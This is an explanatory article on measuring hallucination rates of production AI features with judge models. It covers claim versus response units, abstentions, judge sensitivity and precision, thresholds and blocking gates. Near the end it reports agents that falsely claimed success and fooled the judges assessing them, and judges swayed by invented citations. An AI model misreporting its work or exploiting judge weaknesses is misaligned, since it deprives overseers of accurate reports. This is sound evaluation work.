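# Measuring hallucination rates of AI features in production with a judge model

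## What a hallucination rate counts

A hallucination is a statement in a language model's output that is false or not supported by the source it should be based on. A hallucination that invents something, such as a citation, a price or an event, is also a fabrication. Hallucinations read as fluently as correct statements, so companies that build language models into products want to know how often they occur. Reading every output by hand costs too much, so many companies have a second model, the judge, read the outputs, usually alongside some evidence, and decide which ones contain a hallucination. The share of outputs that the judge marks is the flag rate. Companies plot this rate for each feature, meaning each use of a model inside a product, with its own prompt, inputs and users.

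Suppose a company's support assistant answers customers' questions about orders and refunds. A judge model checks 10,000 of its responses a week, and this week it flagged 12.5% of them. Nobody can tell whether one response in eight misled a customer without knowing what the judge counts as a hallucination and how often it misclassifies a response.

### Unsupported, or untrue

The definition above contains two standards. Researchers usually call an output faithful, or grounded, when the documents supplied to the model support it, and factual when it is true. Most outputs that meet one standard also meet the other, but an output can meet only one when the documents are wrong or incomplete.

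Suppose a company cut its refund window from 30 days to 14 last month but did not update its help page. Its assistant finds the page and tells a customer that she has 30 days. A judge that compares the response with the page passes it, while a judge given the current policy flags it. The assistant also tells another customer that bank transfers can take longer over a weekend. This is true, but no help page mentions it, so a judge given only the help pages flags it, while a judge with a search engine passes it.

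Developers make similar distinctions when they test models. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the testing report published with the model. It lists factual hallucinations and input hallucinations as separate failure modes.

A summary is judged only against its source document. If a report gives the wrong year for a merger, a summary that repeats the wrong year is accurate by that standard, and one that silently corrects it adds something that is not in the source. An open-ended chatbot often has no supplied document, so its answers can only be judged by whether they are true. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, a help page for users, accordingly describes hallucinations as responses that are not factually accurate. Its examples include invented quotes and references as well as overconfident answers to ambiguous questions, which extends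 the term to how an answer is expressed.

The support assistant should base its answers on the help pages and the customer's order record, but a customer can still miss a deadline if the help page gives the wrong date. The company probably wants to count both answers that its sources don't support and answers that repeat a source's error. It probably also wants to log them separately, since an editor has to correct an outdated page, while an invented discount requires a change to the prompt or the model.

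This makes it hard to rank features by their rates. If the same company's summariser has a rate of 3% and its assistant 12.5%, the summariser may still be repeating any number of falsehoods from its inputs unflagged, and some of the assistant's flagged remarks may be true. Smaller decisions about the definition can also change a ranking. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that check whether citations are genuine, and had to decide whether a real paper listed under the wrong conference is a hallucination, a question academic venues have not agreed on. Rescoring the entries that describe a real work inaccurately put a different tool first.

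### Claims, responses and conversations

A rate also needs a denominator. One can count wrong claims among all claims, or responses with at least one wrong claim among all responses, or do the same for whole conversations. If errors fell independently, it would be easy to get from claims to responses. Let a response make k claims, each wrong with probability e. All k are right with probability (1 − e)^k, so the response contains at least one error with probability

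1 − (1 − e)^k.

If the invented support assistant makes five claims per response and gets 2% of them wrong, 9.6% of its responses contain at least one error (1 − 0.98^5 = 0.096), nearly five times the claim error rate. Suppose a new prompt cuts the claim error rate to 1.5% but lengthens responses to seven claims each. The response error rate rises to 10.0% (1 − 0.985^7), so a customer is slightly more likely to get an answer with a mistake in it even though the assistant gets a smaller share of its claims wrong.

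In practice, errors cluster in certain responses. When the assistant retrieves the page for the wrong product, most of what it says about that product will be wrong, and any claim that builds on an earlier mistake will repeat it. Some questions are also harder than others. In 1,000 responses of five claims each, a 2% error rate means 100 wrong claims. Those could affect anywhere from 20 responses (2%), if every claim in them is wrong, to 100 responses (10%), if each has one wrong claim. The formula's 9.6% is near the top of that range, so it tends to overstate the response rate. Converting one rate into the other requires data on how the errors are distributed across responses.

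Similarly, the share of responses with a hallucination doesn't determine the share of conversations with one. If the week's 10,000 responses come from 2,500 conversations of four responses each, and 1,000 responses contain a hallucination, the share of affected conversations could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. It would be 34% if hallucinations occurred independently across responses. The conversation is arguably the unit closest to what the company cares about, because a customer usually arrives with one problem. It is also the coarsest, because a conversation with one wrong date counts the same as one that was wrong in every response.

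The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) compared four models, all long superseded, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Both the models and the model that graded them could browse the web. The first three columns below come from OpenAI's chart, and the last is calculated from them.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
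|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |

o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o when scored by claims but slightly worse when scored by responses, so a team choosing between them on one of these rates would have picked a different model had it used the other. Length probably explains part of this. o3 made about 8.8 claims per response against GPT-4o's 7.8, so even with a marginally lower error rate it made more wrong claims per response. The gaps are small, and the grader agreed with people on only 75% of the claims they checked, so these results are weak evidence that either model was more accurate.

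Besides using different units, OpenAI counted both minor and major errors in the claim rate but only major ones in the response rate. This helps explain why the two figures for gpt-5-thinking are so close, at 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses. Responses contained about 7.5 claims each, so if errors were independent, 29% of responses would contain at least one. The exclusion of minor errors and the clustering of errors in the same responses could each account for much of the difference between 29% and 4.8%, but the published figures do not separate the two effects.

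OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, used both measures again that December and found the new model on par with its predecessors or slightly better. A short news report by Lyubimova puts the rates at 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking, against 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. If those numbers are right, the older model's claim rate had dropped to a quarter of its August value while its response rate had risen by half. A change in the prompts, the grader or the way the grader divides a response into claims would explain that more easily than a change in the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) counted answers without errors instead. With search on, GPT-5.2 Thinking reached 93.9% and GPT-5.1 Thinking 91.2%; with search off, the figures were 88.0% and 87.3%.

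For its 2026 models, OpenAI switched to a harder sample, conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. In the April card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response. For GPT-5.6, in July, OpenAI measured whether a response contained any error and whether it repeated the error the user had reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, uses the same two measures and warns that error rates on such conversations are much higher than in production. The hallucination sections of these three cards give no rate for ordinary traffic.

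### Severity and abstentions

The support assistant needs its own rule on severity. A wrong refund deadline can cost a customer money, while a slightly wrong name for a menu item wastes a few seconds. If both get the same flag, a drop in wrong menu names can hide a rise in wrong deadlines. The company can ask the judge to grade the severity of each error it flags and plot the grades separately, though the judge can get the grades wrong too.

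Abstentions, the outputs that decline to answer or admit to not knowing, raise a different difficulty. An assistant that offers to pass the customer to a colleague has usually said nothing false. Whether that response belongs in the denominator is a matter of choice, and the choice can move the rate a long way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. For gpt-5-thinking-mini the figures were 22%, 26% and 52%. Three different hallucination rates follow from the same answers:

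| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The bottom row is a published convention. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses and reports accuracy and hallucination rate separately. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* defines the hallucination rate as the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct, so correct answers are excluded from the denominator. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The rate is informative about how a model responds to questions it does not answer correctly, but badly misleading if read as the frequency of false answers.

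When a product dashboard divides by all outputs, the hallucination rate falls if the assistant declines more often, even if its answers are no better. Abstentions can also be wrong. If the assistant replies that the company has no policy on late returns, it is making a claim that the judge can check against the company's documents.

### The judge's verdict against the truth

Suppose the invented company has written down its definition. It counts a response as hallucinated if any statement in it is false, or lacks support in the help pages and the order record, and it keeps abstentions in the denominator. The share of responses that meet this definition is the true rate. A response may be hallucinated or not, and the judge may flag it or not, which gives four possible outcomes. The week's 10,000 responses divide among them as follows.

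| | Contains a hallucination | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 800 | 450 | 1,250 |
| Judge passes | 200 | 8,550 | 8,750 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The dashboard shows only the totals on the right. The flag rate is 12.5% (1,250 of 10,000), and the true rate is 10% (1,000 of 10,000). Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated responses that the judge flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of sound responses that it passes, here 8,550 of 9,000, or 0.95; the remaining 0.05 is the false-positive rate. Precision, calculated from the top row, is the share of flagged responses that contain a hallucination, here 800 of 1,250, or 0.64.

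The manager who read the dashboard as one misleading response in eight was slightly wrong. The flag rate is higher than the true rate because the judge raised 450 false alarms and missed only 200 misleading responses. If there had been 200 of each, the two rates would have matched even though the judge had made 400 errors. More than a third of the flagged responses are sound, so someone who reads them will get a worse impression of the judge than they would from the flag rate alone.

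A judge's sensitivity means little without its specificity. Kim and colleagues tested models as citation checkers without database access. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 caught similar shares of the bad citations (91.1% and 90.6%), but DeepSeek-V3.2 also flagged 70.2% of the valid ones, compared with 15.4% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Precision depends on the true hallucination rate as well as on the judge. If the support assistant improved until only 200 of its 10,000 responses contained a hallucination, the same judge would flag 160 of those and 490 of the other 9,800. Precision would fall from 64% to 25%. The flag rate would fall by about half, from 12.5% to 6.5%, while the true rate would fall by four-fifths.

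## How a judge turns an output into a flag

Suppose a customer asks the invented company's assistant whether she can still return her headphones. It replies: "Your headphones arrived on 6 March, so you can return them until 5 April. Return postage is free, and you can print a label from your account page. We refund your card within five working days of getting them back." Two of these statements are hallucinations under the company's definition. The 5 April deadline follows from the outdated help page, but it is false because the return window is now 14 days. The promise of free postage is unsupported because the help page doesn't mention postage.

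### From response to verdict

The application first has to log the response together with the exact text that the model received. Suppose an editor corrects the help page that evening and the judge runs overnight. If the judge fetches the page again, it finds a 14-day window and flags the date as a contradiction. The flag is right, but anyone who reads it will conclude that the model misread the page, when it followed the version it was given. The judge needs the old page to confirm that the model followed it, and the current policy to confirm that the date is false. Logging tools may not keep this text by default. In the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, capturing prompts and outputs is opt-in, as the software vendor TrueFoundry points out.

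The next step is to split the response into claims that each make sense alone. This response contains five, and the last should read "The company refunds the customer's card within five working days of receiving the returned headphones." If the splitter drops the condition at the end, the judge checks a promise that the assistant never made. Marking what kind of evidence each claim needs also helps. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tagged each claim as being about the guidelines or about the patient. Its checker skipped the patient claims, because no guideline can confirm a particular person's symptoms. Likewise, only the order record can confirm when the headphones arrived.

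Some outputs are hard to judge in parts. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, judged coding answers whole because a line of code may call a function that the same answer defines further up. A judge that saw only that line would search the web for the function, find nothing, and flag it as invented.

The evidence limits what the judge can catch. Masimov and colleagues checked the same answers with the same model but searched the guidelines in four different ways. When the search treated each table as a single block, the model's first-pass flags included 63 real hallucinations. When it treated each recommendation separately and looked only in the relevant section, they included 78. A poor search also causes false alarms. If it returns the page on exchanges instead of the one on refunds, the judge finds no support for the five-day refund and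 flags a sound claim.

For each claim, the judge decides whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or does neither. The invented company flags a response if the evidence contradicts or fails to support even one claim. Under this rule, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of sound claims will wrongly flag 4.9% of sound responses with five claims (1 − 0.99^5) and 9.6% of those with ten, if its mistakes are independent. A prompt that makes answers longer can therefore raise the flag rate even if every added claim is sound.

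Finally, the company stores the flag with the judge version. OpenTelemetry has standard fields for an evaluation's name, label and explanation, but interpreting a flag rate later also requires knowing the judge's model, prompt, evidence source and threshold. These can change by accident. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a ready-made judge with two tiers. The Classic tier gives lower scores to reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, while the Standard tier allows for them. An update that leaves out the tier setting resets the judge to Classic, so the flag rate could rise suddenly even though the assistant hasn't changed.

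### Kinds of judge

The smallest judges are entailment classifiers, which decide whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. They should handle the postage claim well, since no passage supports it. The return date is harder because it follows only from adding the help page's 30 days to the delivery date in the order record, and a classifier that reads one passage at a time never gets both together. *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, Biswas and Vernier's account of the detector they built at the monitoring company Datadog, says that small models begin to fail when the context and answer are long and involve layers of reasoning.

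A token-level detector reads the context, question and answer together and labels each token of the answer (a word or part of one) as supported or unsupported. It can flag only the word "free" in the sentence about postage. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes one such detector, which is part of a system called HaluGate. On its own, the detector had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) of only 59%. It missed nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags were false alarms. HaluGate therefore passes each flagged span to an entailment classifier, which removes the flag if the context supports the span. The post gives no score for the two models combined. HaluGate checks answers against the results of tool calls, such as database lookups. If the assistant answers a factual question without calling a tool, HaluGate can only mark the answer as unverified.

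Larger judges are language models. Some developers fine-tune one for the task, as Patronus AI did with Lynx, while others write instructions for a general model. Datadog prompts the judge to list every disagreement between the context and the answer, quote both, and label each disagreement a contradiction or an unsupported claim. The judge can still withdraw a disagreement after quoting the passages. It reasons in free text, then a smaller model puts the result into a fixed format, and ordinary code produces the verdict.

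Biswas and Vernier compared these approaches on RAGTruth, a set of human-labeled model responses. The models are old, but the pattern in the results is still useful.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx (8B) | 0.637 | 0.861 | 0.733 |
| GPT-4o with the Lynx prompt | 0.905 | 0.681 | 0.777 |
| GPT-4o with the Datadog prompt | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.810 |

The new Datadog prompt made GPT-4o catch more hallucinations but also raise more false alarms, much as a lower threshold would. Its F1 score was higher than the Lynx prompt's, but on HaluBench, a partly synthetic test set, GPT-4o scored slightly higher with the Lynx prompt (0.862 against 0.844).

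All of these judges treat the context as correct, so they cannot detect that a help page is outdated. A judge with web search might find the new policy on the company's public site, but it could not find the customer's order record there. It also has to read the full pages it finds. SAFE, a widely used earlier method, checks claims against only the snippets on a search results page, so a true claim can look unsupported when the evidence is in a table or footnote. Fan and colleagues built a judge that opens web pages and PDFs and searches up to five times, stopping when it has enough evidence. It agreed with human annotators on whether a source supported a claim in 87.9% of cases, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The test covered only about 120 claims from ten responses, so the difference is roughly seven claims.

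OpenAI published the full prompts of a web-search judge in its GPT-5 system card. OpenAI ran this judge on LongFact and FActScore, two public sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. It is separate from the grader that OpenAI used on production-like conversations. The judge is the reasoning model o3, and it works in two steps:

1. It lists the factual claims in the response that are relevant to the prompt, each as a self-contained sentence, leaving out repetitions and anything fictional.
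2. It checks the claims in batches of ten, making up to three web searches per claim, and marks each claim true, false or unsure.

The judge receives the original prompt and response with each batch of claims, because the step that lists the claims can misstate them. If the evidence contradicts a listed claim but not the original statement in the response, the judge should not count an error. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, which was also the judge.

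The "unsure" verdict needs a separate rule. Suppose 6 of 100 claims are false and the judge is unsure about another 10. The error rate is 6% if unsure claims count as correct, 6.7% if they are excluded, and 16% if they count as errors. For the support assistant, "unsure" will usually mean that neither the help pages nor the order record covers the claim, which makes it a hallucination under the company's definition.

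### Checking the flags with a second model

A company can also run two judges in sequence. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) used this method to test a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Ren tried three language models with three prompts each and gave all nine combinations the same 2,989 questions with the correct guideline passages, so any departure from the passages came from the model and not from a failed search. The detector Lynx-70B first passed or failed every answer. It had high sensitivity, but its precision was only 0.36 to 0.57, because it also failed answers that left something out or declined to help. A second model, gpt-5, then sorted the failed answers into contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions, refusals and unclear cases. Only the first two counted as hallucinations.

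Ren rejected another candidate judge, gpt-oss-120b, which scored other parts of the same evaluation. It failed validation tests that Ren had set in advance, because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. That mistake can reverse a comparison like Ren's between two prompts for the deployed model, Gemma 4 E4B, where the original prompt made the assistant evasive and the new one made it more forthcoming.

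| Flagged answers, out of 2,989 | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 51 | 44 |
| Unsupported additions | 28 | 55 |
| Omissions | 63 | 26 |
| Refusals | 27 | 7 |
| Total of these | 169 | 132 |

A judge that counted all four categories would have shown an improvement, with flags falling from 169 to 132. But contradictions and unsupported additions together rose from 79 to 99, or from 2.6% to 3.3% of all answers.

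These counts do not quite fit the precision Ren reports for Lynx. In eight of the nine combinations, contradictions and unsupported additions make up more than 57% of the flags in the four named categories. Either there were more unclear cases than Ren suggests, or the precision figures come from a different sample.

A second pass can remove flags but cannot recover hallucinations that the first pass missed. The invented company's judge could use two passes like this. A first-pass detector with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.80 would flag 950 of the 1,000 hallucinated responses and 1,800 of the 9,000 sound ones. If the second model kept 800 of the 950 correct flags and 450 of the 1,800 false ones, the pair would have the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 assumed so far.

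To estimate what Lynx had missed, Ren had gpt-5 read 50 answers that Lynx had passed for each combination. The adjusted hallucination rates ranged from 19% to 96%. The combination with the highest adjusted rate used the most verbose model and had the lowest original rate, 0.97%. According to Ren, gpt-5 had counted sound medical detail as unsupported whenever it was missing from the three supplied passages, so the adjusted rate mostly measured answer length. That is a good reason to distrust the 96%, but unsupported additions count towards the original rate too, so the 0.97% may be low partly because Lynx let such detail through.

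### Decision models

Decision models are a recent, cheaper kind of judge. They choose from a fixed set of verdicts and return a probability for each, without writing text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports an October comparison of five of them with gpt-6-sol, a general OpenAI model, on 9,852 items from six labelled datasets. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

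| Type of error | jev | d1 | clef | pplx | gpt-6-luna | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 75.0 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 78.9 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| Fabricates or overclaims | 80.7 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 82.0 |
| Conflicts with the source or lacks its support | 82.5 | 75.8 | 68.2 | 82.7 | 64.0 | 82.7 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 73.3 | 67.0 | 77.1 |
| Breaks an instruction | 61.8 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 71.1 | 54.2 | 78.9 |

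The third row is closest to the support assistant's task. In that row, pplx, from Perplexity, matched gpt-6-sol at under 1% of the cost. The recorded costs work out to about $0.34 per 10,000 responses judged with pplx and $41 with gpt-6-sol. The decision models did worse at finding self-contradictions and broken instructions, but the company doesn't count a broken instruction, such as an ignored word limit, as a hallucination.

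The two judges tie in the third row but tend to make opposite errors. pplx missed 31.5% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound responses, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. At these error rates, pplx would flag 973 of the invented assistant's 10,000 weekly responses (9.7%), and gpt-6-sol would flag 3,533 (35.3%).

The tie may also not hold for a current product, because the responses behind that row came from older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. pplx reached 85% on responses from Llama 2 but only 54% on those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, little better than guessing, while gpt-6-sol scored 78% and 80% on the same two groups. If errors in newer models' answers are even subtler, pplx's overall score overstates how well it would detect them.

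Liu and colleagues also sent jev the 20% of these items that pplx was least confident about, which raised balanced accuracy to 84.6% at about 1% of gpt-6-sol's cost. They chose that percentage using the same items they tested it on. When they used separate items to choose it, accuracy was 84.2% and the lead over gpt-6-sol was no longer statistically significant. It may be impossible to repeat the comparison exactly, because the logs for four of the six models don't include a version.

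### Moving the threshold

Many judges produce a score, and the threshold determines which scores become flags. Suppose the invented judge estimates the probability that a response contains a hallucination and flags it above 0.5. The company could choose a different threshold, with results like these, which are also invented:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Hallucinated responses flagged | Sound responses flagged | Flag rate |
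|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 920 | 1,350 | 22.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 800 | 450 | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 600 | 90 | 6.9% |

Every row covers the same 10,000 assistant responses, 1,000 of which contain a hallucination. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 nearly halves the flag rate but doesn't change the number of hallucinations.

A high score means a likely hallucination in some products and a well-supported response in others. HaluGate scores how likely a token is to be unsupported, with a default threshold of 0.8, so raising the threshold produces fewer flags. AWS scores how well the source supports the response and blocks anything below the threshold, so raising the threshold produces more flags. Anyone who moves a threshold from one product to the other has to reverse it.

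Some judges' verdicts also change little when the threshold moves. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, gpt-6-sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its errors. Moving its threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 would change at most 12% of its verdicts and leave most of its errors uncorrected.

### Recording or blocking

The gate determines what happens after a flag. vLLM offers four options for HaluGate: log the flag, attach a warning that other software can read, add a warning to the response itself, or replace the response with an error message. The AWS check can block a response or only report the result.

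Recording does not delay the customer, so the company can use a slow judge, run it overnight or check only a sample. Blocking makes every customer wait for the verdict, even when the answer is sound. HaluGate adds 76 milliseconds at the median and 162 at the 99th percentile. The claim-checking pipeline for financial questions in *FinGround* (2026) takes 2.4 seconds at the median and 3.8 at the 95th percentile, with over half of it spent splitting and verifying claims. Blocking also conflicts with streaming, where the customer reads the answer as the model writes it. AWS warns that its check may mark a streamed answer as irrelevant only after the customer has received all of it.

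The cost in money depends on how many responses reach the expensive stages. HaluGate first uses a small classifier to pick out the queries that call for facts. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) gives the expected cost per query as

C_filter + p × (C_detector + k × C_explainer),

where p is the share of queries that need checking, k is the average number of flagged spans, and the explainer is the entailment classifier that examines each span. If half the queries need checking, the filter roughly halves the cost of the later stages. It also changes the denominator. If the judge would have passed every response that the filter skips, the flag rate among judged responses is twice the rate among all responses. Web search adds a further charge. Fan and colleagues paid about $0.11 for the searches on some 120 claims, so the invented assistant's 50,000 weekly claims would cost about $46 at that rate,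 before paying for the judge model.

Blocking flagged responses also withholds some sound ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the hypothetical judge would block 450 sound responses a week and still miss 200 hallucinated ones. At 0.8, it would block only 90 sound responses but miss 400 hallucinated ones. The company could use a different threshold for each purpose, blocking at 0.8, where most flags are right, and recording flags at 0.5 for the dashboard. It would then have to measure the hallucination rate before blocking, since blocking changes the rate among the responses customers receive.

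Rewriting a flagged response avoids withholding it, but if the flag is wrong, the rewrite can make a correct statement false. Masimov and colleagues had a model rewrite each claim that their checker rejected, up to three times. The final answers still contained 49 real errors among the rejected claims, and the rewriting had introduced 17 of them.

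## What judges miss and what they flag wrongly

Each week the hypothetical company's judge misses 200 hallucinated responses and flags 450 sound ones. Such errors tend to cluster in certain kinds of response. Some causes of error lower the flag rate and others raise it, so the company has to know which ones affect its judge before it can interpret a change on the dashboard.

### A gate that caught nothing

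In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions and places the order once the customer confirms it. A program generated the test conversations, each with five to nine customer messages. A judge model scored every conversation on three points: whether the agent understood the request, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. The judge could also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate gate decided whether the conversation passed.

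People then read the transcripts and found nine recurring problems in one batch, two of which the gate had caught. In another batch, of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the gate had caught. Some of the defects in the study are hallucinations, such as a cart summary with an item the customer never added, but others are different kinds of mistakes, such as placing an order without a clear confirmation.

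Zhang and colleagues identify three causes:

- **The evidence spans several turns.** One customer asks what is in her cart, mentions that she has just realised she is allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm anyway. The confirmation looks fine until someone compares it with the cart and the allergy. A judge that scores only the latest reply cannot make that comparison.
- **The rubric has no category for the defect.** Of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers found across all batches, 15 concerned the state of the cart, the confirmation rules, recovery from a misunderstanding, or safety. None of the judge's three scores covers these.
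- **The gate ignores the judge's scores.** It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded check.

In the logs of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 bug notes. Of these, 114 described a problem with the confirmation or the cart, and the judge scored 113 of those under brand voice. None of the 125 notes led to a failure. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not replied.

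The gate's zero is therefore weak evidence about the judge model. The notes weaken the single-turn explanation, since the judge evidently had enough context to flag many possible problems that spanned several turns. But that doesn't mean the notes were correct. The judge wrote one in 57% of conversations, while two people who independently labelled a sample of 80 found defects in 15 and 9 conversations. Between them, they found defects in 16, or 20%. Unless that sample was unusually clean, more than half of the notes may have been false alarms, and a gate that failed every conversation with a note would have blocked many sound ones.

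The exact recall figures probably won't carry over to other products. All the data come from one brand, and the program favoured complicated orders, where the gate was weakest. The batches were also small, so the 95% confidence interval for two out of nine is 6% to 55%. A single analyst established the 23 defects.

All three causes lower the flag rate, and a disconnected gate can keep it at zero no matter how bad the outputs are. The invented company can test for this by sending a few conversations with known hallucinations through its full production system and counting how many reach the dashboard. If the judge's raw output describes an error that the dashboard leaves out, the fault is in the rubric or the wiring, and a new category or a few lines of code may fix it. Errors that span several turns are harder to catch because the judge needs the whole conversation and the state of the order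 before and after each reply. Zhang and colleagues proposed both changes but tested neither.

### Judges that pass too much

A correctly set up judge can still approve almost everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had each model judge all the feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias.

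Overall accuracy can hide how much invalid feedback a judge misses, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that approves 96% of the valid feedback and catches 25% of the invalid feedback would be 90.7% accurate, while one that approves everything would be 92.5% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so its accuracy would be about 81.5%. A team that chose its judge by accuracy would therefore pick one that approves everything over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

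A judge with a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.96 would flag 250 of the invented assistant's 1,000 hallucinated responses and 360 of its 9,000 sound ones. The flag rate would be 6.1%, while the true hallucination rate is 10%.

The models in that experiment are old, and current judges don't all err in the same direction. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, gpt-6-sol missed few hallucinations but wrongly flagged over a quarter of the sound responses. *OSReward* (2026), a July test of judges that assess computer-using agents, found that the judges wrongly accepted failed runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. The judges relied more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so a failed run that ended with a claim of success often passed. A company can find out which error its judge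 makes more often by measuring sensitivity and specificity separately, on a labelled set with enough hallucinations.

One remedy is to let a minority of judges overrule the rest. Jain and colleagues marked feedback as invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges did. After they repaired missing verdicts, their worst estimate of a model's share of valid feedback was off by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 under a majority vote. But this veto caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. In 1,000 items with 75 invalid ones, it would produce about 23 correct flags and 42 wrong ones. The total of 65 is close to 75 only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, so the veto is better at estimating the rate than at finding the bad items. It also needs 14 judge calls per item, and setting the threshold at four required human labels.

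### Missing evidence and persuasive wording

Missing support is harder for a judge to detect than a contradiction, because the judge has to rule out every passage in the source instead of finding one that conflicts with the claim. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) gave seven models the full text of New York court decisions and asked whether each decision supported a claim about it. The best models were right up to 97% of the time. Across the models, claims that the decision didn't address were harder to catch than claims it contradicted, and plausible but fabricated citations caused the largest drop in performance.

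The judge in this example is therefore more likely to miss the promise of free postage, which no help page mentions, than a date that the page contradicts. This lowers the flag rate, especially for features that tend to add plausible details. To measure the effect, the company can insert invented details into sound responses and count how many the judge flags. It could also require the judge to quote a supporting passage for every claim it accepts, though this would make verdicts longer and slower.

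Judges do even worse when they are given no evidence at all. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges with and without the source documents. On one set of labelled claims, their balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source, a little better than guessing, and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Choosing a judge that cost over ten times as much made far less difference. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that its passages didn't include this information. A judge that saw only this reply passed it all three times. When given the passages, the judge found a price range in the first one and flagged the reply.

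Kumar and colleagues also found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still caught 98% of the errors it could find with the full text, so supplying evidence need not be expensive. But giving the judge a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A retrieval fault can thus lower the flag rate by leaving the judge without evidence, or raise it by supplying the wrong page. Rerunning a few labelled responses with the correct page attached by hand shows whether retrieval is the cause.

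Invented citations can also sway a judge, though a confident tone now has little effect. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a factual question. When the incorrect answer sounded certain and the correct one hedged, the models still chose correctly 92% to 99% of the time. When the incorrect answer cited invented research, they chose correctly only 51% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A hallucinated citation can therefore make a judge more likely to miss the false claim it supports.

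A warning about this raised the scores to between 75% and 91% and added only a few words to the judge's prompt. Asking the judge to criticise its first verdict and reconsider helped less, with scores of 66% to 84%, and required more model calls. Judging one response against a help page is a different task, so the company should measure the effect on its own judge by adding invented sources to responses it already knows are wrong.

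### Longer answers

When comparing two answers, current judges still tend to prefer the longer one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found this bias in all five of the 2026 judge models it tested, although their preference for whichever answer came first had almost disappeared. Stronger models are less susceptible. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how much harmless padding sways verdicts, and scored a very small model at 0.55 and the strongest at about 0.13.

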